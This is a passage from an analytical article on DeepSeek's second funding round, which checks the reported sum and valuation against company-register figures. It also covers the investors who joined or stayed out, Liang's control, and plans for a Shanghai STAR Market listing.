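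Liang could have used the demand to raise the price instead. To get 105.5 billion yuan for the 9.1% of the company he had planned to sell, he would have needed a pre-money valuation of 1,055 billion yuan, more than twice the one he accepted. No source explains why he sold more shares at the old price.

### Checking the price against the company register

The price is easier to establish than the reason for it. On 19 November Chinese media reported a change in DeepSeek's entry in the public company register. Its registered capital had risen from 16.447496 million yuan to 19.918707 million, according to IT Home. These nominal sums are tiny beside the money raised, but their proportions indicate how much of the company the new investors received:

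19.918707 − 16.447496 = 3.471211 million yuan of new capital

3.471211 ÷ 19.918707 = 17.427% of the enlarged company

If investors paid 105.5 billion yuan for that share, the valuation follows:

105.5 ÷ 0.17427 ≈ 605.4 billion yuan post-money

605.4 − 105.5 = 499.9 billion yuan pre-money

The result almost exactly matches the 500 billion that Caijing reported in August. It is also consistent with Radar Digital's *DeepSeek reportedly raised US$ 15 billion with Tencent and CATL* (2026), which gives a valuation of about $75 billion before the new money.

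Most press reports put the post-money valuation at 615.5 billion yuan. That number comes from The Information's report of 30 October, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) repeats it. But 105.5 billion is only 17.14% of 615.5 billion, which fits the register less well. The extra 10 billion yuan could be an addition error or could reflect an unreported detail of the deal.

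The calculation assumes that registered capital tracks ownership. In a Chinese limited company it normally does, although shareholders may agree to divide profits or votes differently. The first round offers a test, because Korrun's stock-exchange filing gives an independent price for it. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 15 million yuan in April to 16.447 million by August, so the new capital was 8.8% of the total. Outside investors had paid about 31 billion yuan:

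31 ÷ 0.088 ≈ 352 billion yuan

Korrun's filing implies 351 billion. The match holds only if Liang's own 20 billion yuan bought no new capital at that stage, which would mean the first round created fewer new shares than its full size suggests. He may have invested the money through the April increase, when he raised his direct stake, but no source describes how he invested it.

The calculation also assumes that the whole increase belongs to the second round and that there were no other buyers, such as employees. 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026) ("DeepSeek's operating company raises its capital 15-fold in three years") shows that the register still had the old figure on 26 August, so the increase came after the restart. 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026) ("DeepSeek's second round lands: who are the 31 investors?") reports that Hangzhou Chengyan holds 17.265% of DeepSeek. The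 remaining 0.162% would have cost about 980 million yuan at the same price. The state AI fund, which bought its shares directly in the first round, reportedly invested about 1 billion yuan in the second.

Even so, the register fixes only a ratio. If the round had raised 100 billion yuan for the same 17.427%, the pre-money valuation would have been 474 billion. The larger sum has separate support, however, because the register also lists each investor's share of Hangzhou Chengyan. Tencent has 9.5653%, and The Information had reported three weeks earlier that it was paying 10 billion yuan:

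10 ÷ 0.095653 ≈ 104.5 billion yuan for the whole partnership

104.5 + 1 = 105.5 billion yuan with the state AI fund

The Information had also reported payments by other investors, such as Monolith and the private equity firm Boyu Capital, and their shares imply the same total. The round's size of 105.5 billion yuan and its pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan are therefore better supported than almost any other figures in this affair, though DeepSeek has confirmed neither.

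The register does not show whether all the money has arrived, because a Chinese company can register capital that its shareholders have promised but not yet paid. Hangzhou Chengyan's own registered capital of 3.44 billion yuan does not show this either, because it is just a thousand times the nominal capital that the partnership holds in DeepSeek.

### Who joined and who stayed out

The register lists 31 new partners in Hangzhou Chengyan. They represent slightly fewer investors, because CATL invested through three funds and the state-backed investment bank CICC through two. The table covers the investors from the first round. The second-round sums, except the state AI fund's, come from the partnership percentages in STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) ("DeepSeek's 100-billion-yuan round lands"). The stakes are based on assumed post-money valuations of 351 billion yuan for the first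 round and 605.5 billion for the second.

| Investor | First round (billion yuan) | Second round (billion yuan) | Stake after first round | Stake after second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 10 | 10 | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| CATL and related funds | 5 | 10 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Monolith | 3 | 7.5 | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| IDG Capital | 3 | 3.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| NetEase | 3 | 2.5 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Loyal Valley Capital | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
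| Shixiang | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| State AI fund | 1 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| JD.com | 3 | Not listed | 0.9% | 0.7% |

Every investor that returned now owns a larger part of DeepSeek, including NetEase, which invested less than in June. A person close to the deal told STAR Market Daily that first-round investors had priority for the new shares. JD.com is the only large backer missing from the list. It may have invested through someone else's fund, and no report explains its absence or links that absence to the leak. Liang is not listed as a buyer, so almost all of the 105.5 billion yuan seems to have come from outsiders, compared with about 31 billion in June.

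The newcomers include China Mobile and an arm of the broker CITIC Securities, which each put in about 8 billion yuan. China Telecom, the phone maker vivo, the appliance maker Midea and a fund linked to the delivery company Meituan put in about 3 billion each. The carmaker Geely, the travel company Trip.com and the social media app Xiaohongshu invested smaller sums. Many of these companies could use DeepSeek's models in their products, and STAR Market Daily reports that some of the internet companies plan to do business with DeepSeek.

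Chip companies also invested. The Information listed the memory-chip maker CXMT, its chairman Zhu Yiming, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, among the investors. The register of partners does not name CXMT, but it lists GigaDevice, a chip designer that Zhu founded, and a fund associated with GigaDevice. It also lists a fund from an investment firm linked to SMIC. DeepSeek had invested about 175 million yuan in CXMT's initial public offering in July, according to Zhitong Finance. The two companies therefore have an interest in each other's success, though DeepSeek's stake is far too small to secure it a supply of memory chips.

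By The Information's count, state-backed investors supplied 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round. The register supports the 27% figure, with about 28.7 billion of the 105.5 billion yuan coming from China Mobile, CITIC Securities, China Telecom, CICC, the state AI fund, and funds linked to SMIC and the insurer China Life. This gives the state a larger financial interest in DeepSeek but hardly any formal power, because nearly all of its money went through Hangzhou Chengyan.

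郑 reports that the partnership's investors have no votes in DeepSeek. A company that is 99% owned by Liang manages the partnership, as it does the one from the first round. IT Home puts Liang's own stake at about 67.4% after the new shares. Starting from the 78% he reportedly held after the first round gives a lower figure:

78% × (1 − 0.17427) = 64.4%

At 67.4% Liang would narrowly have the two-thirds majority needed for major decisions, and at 64.4% he would narrowly lack it, but adding just the second-round partnership's votes takes him above 80% either way.

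Some investors stayed out because of this structure. STAR Market Daily reports that one state investor could not join because its rules barred it from investing through such holding vehicles. Others decided to wait after calculating their returns net of taxes and fees. DeepSeek also vetted each fund's backers and rejected one that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. Investors who asked for better terms were mostly told that the terms were not negotiable, and they received little information about the company.

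A September list in 腾讯科技's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026) ("DeepSeek's STAR Market listing accelerates, CITIC may be its tutor") included an investment platform owned by the city of Hefei that is not among the 31 partners. The platform may have dropped out, or it may be a backer of one of the funds. Monolith's fund, for example, has 13 listed companies as backers, including the video site Bilibili and the bubble-tea chain Mixue.

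### The deal before and after the pause

| | Mid-July plan | Restart, 5 August | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing or completion | Late July | Late August | Reported complete 22 October |
| New money | At least 10 billion yuan, up to 50 billion | 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Pre-money valuation | 480 to 500 billion yuan | About 500 billion yuan | About 500 billion yuan |
| Part of the company sold | Up to about 9% | 9.1% | 17.4% |

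The round closed about three months after investors had first expected to sign. The pause can directly account for only about one of those months, the time between the original signing date and the new one in late August. The rest of the delay came after talks resumed, while the round doubled in size and DeepSeek vetted many new backers.

The leaked remarks about Nvidia and the American lead did no visible damage to DeepSeek's ability to raise money. The price held, the sum doubled and, of the large first-round backers, only JD.com is missing. Frightened investors would probably have demanded a lower price, offered less money or left. The result is less surprising given that many of the buyers had been investors since June and could have heard the same remarks in person before they first paid.

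It is harder to say whether DeepSeek would have done better without the leak. Demand rose while the price stayed the same, so Liang might have got a higher price if the round had never stopped. But the pause may also have helped him by accident. If investors had signed in July, before the finished V4-Pro was available, he would have needed a third round to benefit from the interest it attracted. The release of V4-Pro, more expensive chips and the August price rises all came between the two dates, so the effect of the pause cannot be isolated.

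The larger round diluted first-round shareholders more than the one planned in July would have. The 0.8265% stake in Korrun's filing fell to about 0.68%, instead of 0.75%. Its paper value is about 4.1 billion yuan either way, because the additional shares brought in additional cash. The fund that holds the stake had paid 2.9 billion yuan for it.

### Preparing to list in Shanghai

Investors can turn such gains into cash most easily if DeepSeek lists its shares. Reports of a listing first appeared in mid-July, alongside the first reports of the second round. 中央社's *中國AI巨頭DeepSeek準備明年在上海上市* (2026) ("Chinese AI giant DeepSeek prepares to list in Shanghai next year") gave the second quarter of 2027 as the earliest date, with an application before the end of 2026. TMTPost added that DeepSeek aimed to finish its financial statements by the end of December, but the application might be delayed until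 early 2027 if they took longer.

The preparations continued after the pause. On 9 September several outlets reported that DeepSeek had chosen CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies. A source confirmed this to the 21st Century Business Herald, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026) ("Insiders confirm DeepSeek is preparing a STAR Market IPO; CITIC has begun due diligence but no formal tutoring agreement is signed"). CITIC was then examining the company's business and accounts. Its investment arm later paid about 8 billion yuan for about 1.3% of DeepSeek in the second round. CITIC therefore stands to gain if the listing succeeds, though it is also supposed to check the company on behalf of new shareholders.

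In late September DeepSeek hired its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, Yicai reports. He had been a partner at the venture capital arm of Hillhouse, which had stayed out of the first round. A company that wants to list needs someone to answer for its accounts. The Wall Street Journal reported in October that DeepSeek was speeding up preparations for a possible listing early in 2027. In November Yicai reported a timetable of applying at the end of 2026 and listing sometime in 2027.

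A listing application by the end of December looks difficult. Before a Chinese company applies, a securities firm must tutor its managers in the duties of a listed company. The firm reports the start of tutoring to the local securities regulator, and the process normally lasts at least three months. For a December application, tutoring would normally have had to begin by the end of September. DeepSeek and CITIC had not signed a tutoring agreement as of 9 September, and on 19 November STAR Market Daily still reported that DeepSeek planned to start the listing process before the end of the year.

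No listing application had been reported by early December. Coverage of Liang collected by cnyes up to 1 December includes the register change and the robotics recruitment, but no listing documents. DeepSeek may have submitted a draft without it being reported, because since 2025 the Shanghai exchange has let some technology companies go through confidential review before they apply publicly. A listing in early 2027 would still be unusually quick. The chip designer Moore Threads took about five months from its application in 2025 to its first day of trading, which was considered fast.

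The listing will also affect when investors can sell. According to The Information, the five-year lock-up from the first round ends early if DeepSeek lists. 腾讯科技 reports that the second round's lock-up might be three years, to suit the listing rules. Those rules require anyone who bought shares in the 12 months before an application to keep them for three years from purchase. If DeepSeek applies before June 2027, the requirement will cover buyers in both rounds, so they could not sell before the middle of 2029.

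A person in the capital markets told 腾讯科技 in September that DeepSeek could be worth 1.5 to 2.5 trillion yuan once listed, or about 2.5 to 4 times its post-money valuation in the second round. 腾讯科技, which is owned by DeepSeek's largest outside investor, did not name the person or explain how the estimate was made. Recent Chinese listings give the forecast some support, since the robot maker Unitree opened more than 600% above its issue price in August. MiniMax and Zhipu are closer comparisons because they also develop large models, and their shares fell when early investors were free to sell.
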